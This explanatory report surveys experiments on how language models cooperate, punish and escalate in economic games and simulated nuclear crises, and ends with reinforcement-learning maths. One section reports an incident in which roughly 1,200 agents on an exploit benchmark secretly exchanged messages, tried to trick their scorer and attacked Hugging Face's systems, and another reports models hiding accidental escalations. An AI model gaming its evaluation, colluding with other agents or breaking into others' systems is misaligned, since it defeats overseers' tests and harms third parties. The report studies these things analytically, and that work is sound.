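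The written steps may also have steered GPT-4o towards keeping its points. The model generated the steps itself, and in the example that Li and Shirado give, the fifth is to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". By that point the model had turned an open question into a problem of maximising its own points, which favours keeping them.

### Four pairs of models in six games

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each with one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. They ran every game 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them to the other player, who would receive 200. The table shows the share given in the dictator game and the cooperation rates in the other two games, first without reasoning and then with it.

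| Pair | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

In all twelve comparisons, models cooperated less with reasoning than without it, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini went from nearly full cooperation to nearly none, while Claude hardly changed in two of the three games. Even without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so models that answer directly are not always generous.

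The other three games measured willingness to punish. In one, the model stated the smallest offer it would accept in an ultimatum game. In another, it could give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who had failed to return a favour. In the last, it could give up 6 points to punish a player it had watched take points from another.

GPT-4o punished the ungrateful partner 13% of the time and the taker 98% of the time, compared with 4% and 59% for o1. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less in both games. The DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished the ungrateful partner less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they punished the taker more often and demanded larger offers in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1's minimum acceptable offer was 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3.

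These games had only one round, so the punisher couldn't benefit from anyone behaving better later. A model that cared only about its own points would never punish. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in two games but punished the taker every time, so selfishness doesn't describe it well either.

### Mixed groups

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play together in groups of four for ten rounds, running every possible mix of the two models 100 times. They didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while groups of only o1 cooperated about 20% of the time.

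In the mixed groups, the models' cooperation rates converged as GPT-4o cooperated less over the rounds and o1 cooperated more, which suggests that both responded to how the others had played. But GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than o1's rose. Groups with two of each started at about 58% cooperation and ended below 50%.

Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. If three players contribute and one doesn't, the free-rider ends the round with 250 points and the others with 150. All four would have had 200 if everyone had contributed. A company that compared the two models inside one group would conclude that o1 was the better player, but it would earn less by using o1 for all four players than by using GPT-4o for all four.

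Groups of GPT-4o finished with about 1.7 times as many points as groups of o1, although the reported earnings differ by a factor of about five. Li and Shirado give 3,932 points for groups of GPT-4o and 740 for groups of o1. Those figures match the cooperation rates only if they are the whole group's gain compared with keeping all its points, a gain that can be at most 4,000. Each group also received 4,000 points over ten rounds, so the totals are 7,932 and 4,740.

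### The comparison with quick and slow people

The title of Li and Shirado's paper comes from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. They found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute, and concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they take time to think. Other researchers dispute this. Rand defended the theory with a meta-analysis in 2016, but that same year Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni reported that extreme time pressure made people more selfish.

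The human pattern may also reflect confusion about the game. Burton-Chellew and West argue that many people misunderstand public goods games at first. If so, those who take longer may be the ones who work out that contributing loses them money, and quick contributions would be partly mistakes.

The same could be true of models. Llama explained one contribution of 20 tokens as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, each of those tokens would have returned only 0.23 directly, so Llama would gain from contributing only if it influenced what the others did, a possibility Llama did mention. GPT-4o classified the explanations that models gave for their contributions, and judged that 85% of those from the cooperative models appealed to the model's own payoff. These models were apparently also trying to earn points, but expected to do so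 by cooperating.

Li and Shirado propose that models answer generously at first because developers train them on human feedback, which favours considerate answers. They attribute the greed to reasoning techniques that researchers first developed for poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This second explanation is hard to reconcile with their own results, because if the techniques caused the greed, Claude should have become much more selfish too.

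### Does reasoning make models selfish?

The experiment with written steps shows that making GPT-4o reason can reduce its cooperation in one game. The comparisons between paired models are weaker evidence, because any difference in the models' training could also have changed how they play. Li and Shirado assume that the two models in each pair share their training data and algorithms because they were released close together, but o1 and GPT-4o came out seven months apart and their developer hasn't published the details of their training.

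Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking best isolates the effect of reasoning, and this comparison shows the smallest effects on cooperation. Affonso made the same kind of comparison twice with newer models and also found almost no difference. In the game with sanctions, o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, but it should have contributed less if reasoning itself caused selfishness. The o3-mini result at the high setting comes from a single run.

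The prompts probably matter too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed each player its running total and its rank in earlier rounds, and told it to reason about the best strategy, without stating a goal. A player could easily infer that it should collect points or finish first. Pal and colleagues found that a single sentence about maximising points made three models defect almost all the time. A reasoning model may be better at detecting such hints and following them through.

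Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the game as a community project and asked players to consider the best approach for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". With this prompt, the proportion of o1-mini's contributions that were 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69% to 46%. That is a large fall, though it comes from one run. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the wording made little difference, because o1-mini still cooperated far less than Llama.

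A direct test would vary the goal stated in the prompt. If the prompt asks for the highest group total, the correct answer is to contribute everything, and a reasoning model should reach that answer at least as often as a conventional one. If reasoning still reduced cooperation, the cause would have to be something other than the goal. Neither experiment included a prompt that asked for the highest group total.

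Both experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later reasoning models don't all behave like o1. Affonso found, as did de Melo and colleagues, that large recent models, including some reasoning models, cooperate widely in repeated games.

### When calculation protects a shared resource

GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, poses another kind of dilemma, in which agents draw on a shared resource that can run out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the smaller models used up the resource despite good intentions, while stronger models sustained it longer.

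An invented example shows why ability could help here. Five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish and starts full. Whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills, so they can fish at that rate indefinitely. If each takes 12, only 40 remain, which grow to 80. If each takes 12 again, 20 remain, which grow to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake by taking 8 each. Each has then caught 32 tonnes, whereas agents who take 10 a month have caught 40 each by the fourth month.

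An agent that takes 12 tonnes may have failed to work out how much fishing the lake can sustain, rather than being greedy. Better calculation prevents that mistake, and it also shows a self-interested agent that emptying the lake will leave it nothing to catch later. A one-round public goods game has no later rounds to consider, so better calculation leads a self-interested player to keep its points.

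Agents sharing the lake still face a dilemma, because one agent can gain for a while by taking more than the others. Ability alone wouldn't stop an agent that was willing to do this. GovSim counts against the general idea that smarter models are worse at cooperating. It doesn't directly contradict Li and Shirado, because it compared models of different strength, not the same models with and without reasoning.

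### Agents that gave up their own task

*AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, November 2026) reported that some AI agents had sacrificed their own chances of success to help others. The cases come from an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives a fuller account.

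OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible and began looking for ways to trick the program that would score them. About 700 went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

Some of this research required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. METR calls these "self-risking experiments". Some agents recruited volunteers, often from among agents with little budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

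The example in the i24NEWS report appears to be an agent that still had a very large budget. It hesitated to end its run early, and others urged it to do it. The report leaves out an important part of the agent's reasoning. The agent believed it had already seen the answer in a way that would disqualify it, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR couldn't determine how the experiment went.

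This belief matters for interpreting the case because it reduces what an agent thinks it gives up by cooperating. An agent with a 50% chance of completing its task gives up a lot by ending its run, but one that thinks its chance is close to zero gives up almost nothing, so even slight concern for the others could be enough to make it volunteer. Several of the volunteers that METR quotes were in that position, and one recruiter argued to a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose.

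Some other agents did accept a real risk by setting up scripts that would report on the scoring after they had finished. The scripts could have interfered with these agents' own results and couldn't benefit them, and one agent called this altruistic in its written reasoning. But the agent that first proposed the idea removed its own, more ambitious script minutes before submitting its work. It had weighed the risk against the benefit, much as a player in an economic game should, and estimated that the script might carry a risk of more than 20% and would probably add little to what the others knew.

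METR noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. These agents wrote long chains of reasoning, so they are a counterexample to any general rule that reasoning models free-ride. But the incentives favored cooperation more than those in a public goods game do, because a working trick for fooling the scorer would have helped all the other agents and still kept its full value for the agent that found it, unlike a token put in a common fund. In METR's sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 97 gave an interest in the scoring program as a reason, and only 21 mentioned helping others or the group.

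The evidence also has gaps. METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It analyzed only agents that exchanged messages, so we can't tell how many others would have ignored a request for help. And the agents it studied cooperated to cheat on a test and break into another company's systems, so a high cooperation rate within a group can harm everyone outside it.

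i24NEWS reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, about why the agents behaved this way. The agents may have given in to pressure because developers train them to be agreeable. They may have imitated the solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing. Or their training may have rewarded groups of agents for reaching a shared goal. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training.

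The recruiters' messages fit the first explanation, but some agents volunteered without visible pressure. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying each agent's chance of completing its own task, telling the agent that chance, and asking for volunteers with and without encouragement from the others. It would also measure how much an agent will give up for the group when it still has something to lose, which we can't learn from the incident.

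## Holding back in simulated military crises

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner defects can retaliate by defecting in the next round. After a military attack there may be no next round, so holding back is riskier. Several recent experiments test whether models hold back anyway, in games that range from a simple choice between attacking and waiting to nuclear crises of up to 40 turns.

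### An attack that ends the game

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses the simplest design. In each period, two copies of a model choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks, or after ten periods if neither does. The players are told only that the number of periods is unknown. The prompt assigns no points to the outcomes but ranks them in the same order as a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection and doing nothing as cooperation.

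Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third player, telling the players that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. Four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in all. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack. Some of the rates for single models were calculated by subtraction, using the averages that Chupilkin gives with one model left out.

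| Model | Two players | Three players | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 42.5 |

GPT-5 attacked in almost every game, although Pal and colleagues found that it always opened with cooperation in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. It probably behaved differently because nobody can punish an attack in the crisis game. A player who does nothing while the other attacks gets the worst outcome and no chance to respond, and GPT-5 gave this as its reason for attacking first. Of the 52 attacks in the two-player version, 51 came in the first period. The game therefore mostly measures whether a model trusts a player it knows nothing about, and it can't measure reciprocity.

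Whether attacking makes sense depends on payoffs that the prompt doesn't specify. If players score the usual 5, 3, 1 or 0 points each period and an attack ends all further scoring, attacking a peaceful player earns 5 points once, while two periods of peace earn 6. But if players receive a single payoff when the game ends, attacking at once is better. The prompt fits either reading, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet may have interpreted the payoffs differently.

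The missing numbers also matter when the players know which period is last. Under the usual payoffs, both players attack in period 10 and get 1 point each. In period 9, attacking a peaceful player earns 5 points, while waiting earns 3 and then 1, for a total of 4. Attacking is therefore better, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If attacking a peaceful player earned only 3.5 points, however, waiting would be better, and two players who trusted each other could keep the peace until the last period. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases. Gemini nonetheless worked backwards from period 10 and concluded that attacking from the start was the only rational plan. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the ranking alone would have justified that conclusion.

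Adding a third player would lead to more games with attacks even if nobody's behaviour changed, because it takes only one player to attack. If each GPT-5 Mini player attacked half the time, independently of the others, 75% of two-player games and 87.5% of three-player games would end in an attack. The actual rates were 75% and 95%. Claude Sonnet is the clearest case of increased aggression, going from no attacks with two players to attacks in 30% of games with three.

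Chupilkin attributes the peaceful effect of messages to the trust and informal rules that players built with them. One GPT-5 player, for example, proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it a round ahead. But players could not read each other's messages until the period after they were sent, and first-period attacks had already fallen from 51 in games without messages to 33 in games with them. That drop must have come from the prospect of communicating or the different wording of the prompt. The messages themselves could have prevented few later attacks, since only one of the 29 two-player games without messages that got through the first period later ended in an attack.

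### Models and national security experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts, who played in 21 teams. The game was a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the first move, each team set rules for when American ships could fire and how they could use a new AI weapon. In the second, the teams responded after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models played the same game by writing a discussion among six imaginary experts and then stating the team's choices.

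GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 8. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more inclined than the experts to escalate in the first move, with no clear pattern in the second. GPT-3.5, for instance, was more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon fire on its own.

Other results from the same experiment make it hard to call the models more warlike overall. In the first move, both models also favoured holding fire unless fired upon, which Lamparth and colleagues classify as de-escalation. Writing out a discussion made the models more aggressive and brought them closer to the experts, which implies that they were less aggressive than the experts without one. The measure of aggressiveness is also crude, since it counts 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering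 intelligence at home.

The goals in the briefing affected the models' choices. Some briefings listed the president's priorities in order: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation of the crisis. With this list, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, and GPT-4 chose the options for holding fire less often. The two goals ranked above avoiding escalation could justify shooting. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference.

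Both models date from 2023, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares models' actions with what states did, rather than what experts did, using territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. No state used nuclear weapons in those disputes, so they can't serve as a human baseline for how leaders would act in a nuclear war.

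### Nuclear crises between three models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power has better nuclear forces and the other has a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

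Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other's move, announce an intention and then choose an action, which may differ from what they announced. They move at the same time, choosing from a list of 30 actions that Payne ranks with values from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). The models see descriptions of the actions but not the values.

The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels on this scale, as a percentage of its 14 appearances. A model's game against itself counts as two appearances.

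| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher (450+) | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| Nuclear threat against cities or higher (850+) | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 7 | 14 |

At least one side reached the first level in 20 of the 21 games (95%), all except GPT-5.2's game against itself. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) quotes Payne calling nuclear escalation "near-universal". The figure should be read with care, because a game counts if either side reaches the level once in up to 40 turns. Threats against cities also count as nuclear use because they are higher on the scale, even though they involve no strike. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose actions at this level in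 more than about 11% of its moves.

Nuclear strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents reduced their level of force after 18% of moves at the first level or above according to the main text, or 14% according to an appendix.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Losing models did sometimes use less force. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

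### What it takes to win

The rules in Payne's appendices offer a simpler explanation. A single number, the territorial balance, decides who wins. Each turn, the side with the higher-valued action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of 5 points wins at once, and otherwise the side ahead at the end wins. A concession has a negative value, so it widens the gap and loses more territory than standing still. A model playing to win had no reason to concede unless it predicted that the other side would respond by doing less.

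Payne compares the game's structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in this game one side's gain is the other's loss, so mutual restraint adds nothing to the score. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and they avoided war for all 40 turns. The balance ended at −0.48, so one side narrowly lost, although most governments would call the outcome a success for both. Some benchmarks have a similar problem because they score peace as a draw.

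The only penalty for nuclear strikes is the loss of military forces. If both sides use tactical weapons, each loses about 23% of its conventional forces that turn. If both launch everything, each loses 70%. Deaths and ruined cities don't affect the score. The program calculates territory before losses, and lost forces matter only if the game continues, so the winner isn't penalized for a strike that wins the game. The one exception is that the game ends in mutual destruction if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. Payne reports a winner in every game, so this apparently never happened.

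Another rule makes the first nuclear strike more valuable to a player who has threatened cities. Such threats count as a much weaker action until either side has used a tactical nuclear weapon, and then they count in full. Payne included the rule so that a state would have to back its threats with action.

Restraint could therefore help a country only indirectly, by saving forces for later turns or by persuading the other side to hold back. Payne writes that the code never states an ultimate goal for either country, so a model was free to value peace. But the scenarios discourage restraint. In one, allies will defect if the leader appears weak, and in another, a country that fails to strike first faces certain destruction. The models also tracked the territorial balance, which GPT-5.2 called "the only victory metric".

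### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and nine did not. The table shows each model's wins against the other two.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Under a deadline, its average action on Payne's scale rose from 78 to 200, making it about as aggressive as Claude and Gemini, whose averages stayed between 180 and 200 with or without a deadline.

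GPT-5.2's earlier restraint worked in its favour when it escalated, because opponents had come to expect restraint. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 and expected nothing worse than a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 then won outright with a single threat against Claude's cities.

The rules make this change sensible for a player who wants to win. On the last turn, lost forces no longer matter and the opponent can't retaliate, so using nuclear weapons has no remaining drawback. GPT-5.2 reasoned similarly on turn 15 of a contest over mineral deposits. It was behind, had no later turn in which to recover, and faced certain defeat without a nuclear strike. It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. GPT-5 followed the same logic when it defected only in the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round games.

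However, a known last turn can't be the whole explanation, because the games without a deadline also had one, at turn 40. In one of these games, Claude announced on turn 40 that it would move nuclear weapons forward, then threatened GPT-5.2's cities instead.

Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. Some of the prompts for scenarios with deadlines come close to recommending nuclear weapons. One includes the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered". The contest over minerals is better evidence for the deadline's effect, because its prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games. But that prompt also states that the side with more territory on turn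 15 takes everything. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

The number of games is also small. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against the other models, but none of the four without a deadline. If its six wins had been distributed at random among the 12 games, the probability of that result would have been about 3%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in its use of nuclear weapons.

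### Accidents that only escalate

Payne added random accidents to represent misunderstandings and technical failures. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, even a warning, the program might replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, and it was higher when the model itself had judged the risk of miscalculation to be greater. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the escalation was unintended.

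Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came from this rule. In one case it had chosen a final warning (950), and in the other a campaign of several tactical strikes (725), which the program raised by three steps. A few of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text, other footnotes and Payne's plain-language summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), attribute both cases to accidents. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

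The forum post objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict, and that the published totals don't separate them from the models' choices. Accidents affected 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. Payne contrasts Claude's refusal to start an all-out war with the willingness of GPT-5.2 and Gemini, but this comparison is undermined by the fact that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war either. GPT-5.2 also appears to have won both games in which an accident turned its move into all-out war, so accidents may have contributed to two of its six wins under a deadline.

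No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the prompts suggested considering it. Models also assumed their opponents' accidents were deliberate. A leader who wanted to avoid war would have good reason to admit a mistake quickly, but in a contest for territory, a model might do better by letting the other side believe it was reckless. Both Gemini and Claude reasoned this way.

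### Does training on human ratings produce restraint?

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 held back because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get high ratings. Raters tend to prefer answers that sound diplomatic and harmless, so a model might learn to avoid escalation even in a game that rewards it. Payne thinks this training sets a high threshold for violence, which a model can cross when it faces certain defeat. Even in its most extreme moves, GPT-5.2 described its strikes as limited to military targets.

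A 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gives the idea some support. They had five models play countries in a simulated crisis, and the one that escalated most was a version of GPT-4 without this training. But a model without this training is also worse at following instructions, which could also explain the escalation.

The main difficulty is that this kind of training is common among leading models. If it were enough to produce restraint, Claude and Gemini should have held back too. Payne concedes that outsiders can't prove the link, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training. (Panda and Reddie, whose essay comes up below, report the hypothesis the wrong way round, as an explanation of why models escalate.)

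GPT-5.2's restraint also disappeared in another experiment. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the final round of a contest over resources. Only that country had nuclear weapons, the enemy couldn't retaliate, and the country's leaders expected to win. Launching guaranteed victory. Touchent varied whether the country would otherwise lose, was level with its rival or was already winning, and ran each case 30 times. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of five models launched when prompted in English.

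| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |

The other four models launched at least 79% of the time in every case. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when its side was about to win without a strike, so desperation can't be the reason. This fits its behaviour in Payne's games, because this was also a last round with nothing to fear afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when its side would otherwise lose. The Claude models were the most restrained here, although an older one, Claude Sonnet 4, had been the most consistently aggressive in Payne's tournament.

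This design measures restraint more cleanly than Payne's because holding back can't save forces or influence an opponent. A model that declines to launch must therefore be giving weight to something other than the goal in the prompt. The prompt never mentions civilians or ethics, but Claude Sonnet sometimes brought up moral costs anyway. In the English version of the already-winning case, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

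### Training text, disposition or goal

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why models escalate in simulated crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them. They express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 experiments described above, also suspects the training text, according to The Decoder.

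Payne puts more weight on the models' own dispositions, since different models behaved very differently in the same scenario. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that escalation may instead come from the goals that a game's designers give the players.

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, that had a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models began using nuclear weapons.

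This fits the evidence from simpler games, where adding one sentence about winning made most of Pal and colleagues' models defect in every round. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they stress that they can't tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. A list of actions can itself make escalation more likely. Of Payne's 30 options, 21 escalate the crisis and 10 of those are nuclear, so a player choosing at random would escalate 70% of the time.

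The goal can't be the only cause, because Touchent gave every model the same instruction to win, yet launch rates ranged from 0% to 100% when the country was already winning. If models learn from much the same books and articles, training text can't easily explain that range either. The differences must come partly from what each developer does with its model, which supports disposition as an explanation. But disposition alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 held back in some games and always launched in others.

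The best evidence for the influence of training text comes from changing the language. When Touchent translated the prompt into Japanese, Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% in the level case. In a separate test of the already-winning case, with the prompt kept in English, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. The model and its goal were the same, so the difference must have come from something it had learned about the two languages.

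Memories of Hiroshima may not explain this, though. Sonnet also never launched in French when it was already winning, and five of the nine models launched at high rates in every language. The instruction to reason in English also had a large effect. Without it, Sonnet launched in only 40% of runs. Because one added sentence about language can change Sonnet's choice this much, the choice is weak evidence of any settled attitude to nuclear war.

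Instructions can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment, using a small model, Mistral 7B. The model played eight countries, which each chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear attacks. The average score was 6.37 without added instructions. It fell to 2.76 when the prompt asked each country to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting, and the nuclear attacks stopped. Asking the countries to balance their aims against the risks lowered the average to 4.61.

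Reducing the randomness of the model's answers also lowered the average score, to 3.33. It takes 30 peace initiatives to offset one nuclear attack on this scale, so random choices raise the score even if a model has no leaning towards war. Some of the escalation in these experiments may therefore result from this randomness. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it is unclear what they gave up by showing more restraint.

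### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one version of one model in one scenario. The model would either set its own goals or receive them from the designers, and would either write its moves freely or choose them from a list. If assigned goals led to more escalation with both kinds of moves, the goals would be a cause. If choosing from a list led to more escalation with both kinds of goals, part of the escalation found in earlier studies would have come from the lists they used. If escalation were high in all four combinations, the cause would more likely lie in the model.

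Testing one model can't show how much dispositions differ between models, so League and Dawson would later extend the work to several. A tendency that all the models shared could still come from either their training text or similar training methods. To find out which, researchers could further train two copies of a model with public weights, one on accounts of crises that ended peacefully and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. If the first copy escalated less in the same game with the same goal, the text would be responsible for the difference.

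Experiments should also vary the goals they assign. Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, which is hard to do without coercion, so the result may depend more on that particular goal than on having a goal at all. Other versions could tell each side to settle the dispute without war, or to minimize the two countries' combined losses. A model that still used nuclear weapons under the last instruction would be failing at its task, whereas in Payne's games it might have been on its way to winning.

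## Training a model on its own points, sales or votes

Researchers can test how training affects a model by rewarding it for its own points, sales or votes and comparing its behavior before and after. This is more direct than comparing finished models, which can't show whether training made some reasoning models free-ride. Most before-and-after experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program lets the model try many actions, scores the results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely.

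### Why rewarding own points leads to defection

Suppose a player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability p, and the partner with probability q. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player can expect

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q)

points. Training moves p in whichever direction raises this number. The gain from a small increase in p is the derivative,

3q − 5q − (1 − q) = −(1 + q)

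Since q is between 0 and 1, the gain is always between −1 and −2. The learner therefore moves towards defection whatever the partner does, and it moves fastest when the partner is most cooperative.

Two learners who both follow this rule make each other worse off. Suppose each starts by cooperating 90% of the time and earns 2.89 points. Each then changes its probability of cooperating by a tenth of the derivative, which lowers it to 71%. A learner who made this change alone would gain 0.36 points, but because both make it, each loses 0.26. After seven such steps, neither ever cooperates and each earns 1 point.

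Rewarding both players' total points instead changes the derivative to 3 − 2q, which is always positive, so the learner moves towards cooperation. But the derivative is largest when q is zero, so the learner would move fastest towards cooperating with a partner who never cooperates. This makes the learner easy to exploit.

### What memory changes

A player who remembers earlier rounds can reward cooperation and punish defection. Let r be how much more likely the partner is to cooperate in the next round if the player cooperates now, and let δ be the continuation probability. If the player's own later moves don't depend on this round, the gain from cooperating now is

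−(1 + q) + δr(4 − p)

where 4 − p is what the partner's cooperation is worth to the player in the next round. When both players nearly always cooperate, this is positive if δr is more than 2/3. For a tit-for-tat partner r is 1, which gives the threshold of 2/3 from the report's first section.

If both players cooperate half the time and δ is 0.9, cooperating scores higher than defecting only if r is at least 0.48, or 48 percentage points. In most of Han and colleagues' newer models, a partner's cooperation raised the model's chance of cooperating next by only 14 to 24 percentage points. A learner trained against such a model would still learn to defect under these payoffs. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 88 percentage points more often after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, so a learner facing a partner like that should score higher by cooperating.

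Simple learners usually don't get that far. If neither player responds strongly at the start, both move towards defection, leaving little cooperation to respond to. A deeper problem is that a simple learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Much of the benefit of reciprocating comes from how other players learn to treat you, and a simple learner doesn't take this into account.

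Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites found in 1996 that small neural networks trained on their own points tend to end up always defecting. Jakob Foerster and colleagues avoided this in 2018 with LOLA, a method that models how the partner will learn from each move. Their networks learned tit-for-tat, but LOLA's computation grows with the square of the network's size, which makes it impractical for language models.

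### Ordinary training in three games

Language models start with habits learned from human writing, so they might keep cooperating where small networks don't. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played ten-round games against itself, and training rewarded each player for its own points.

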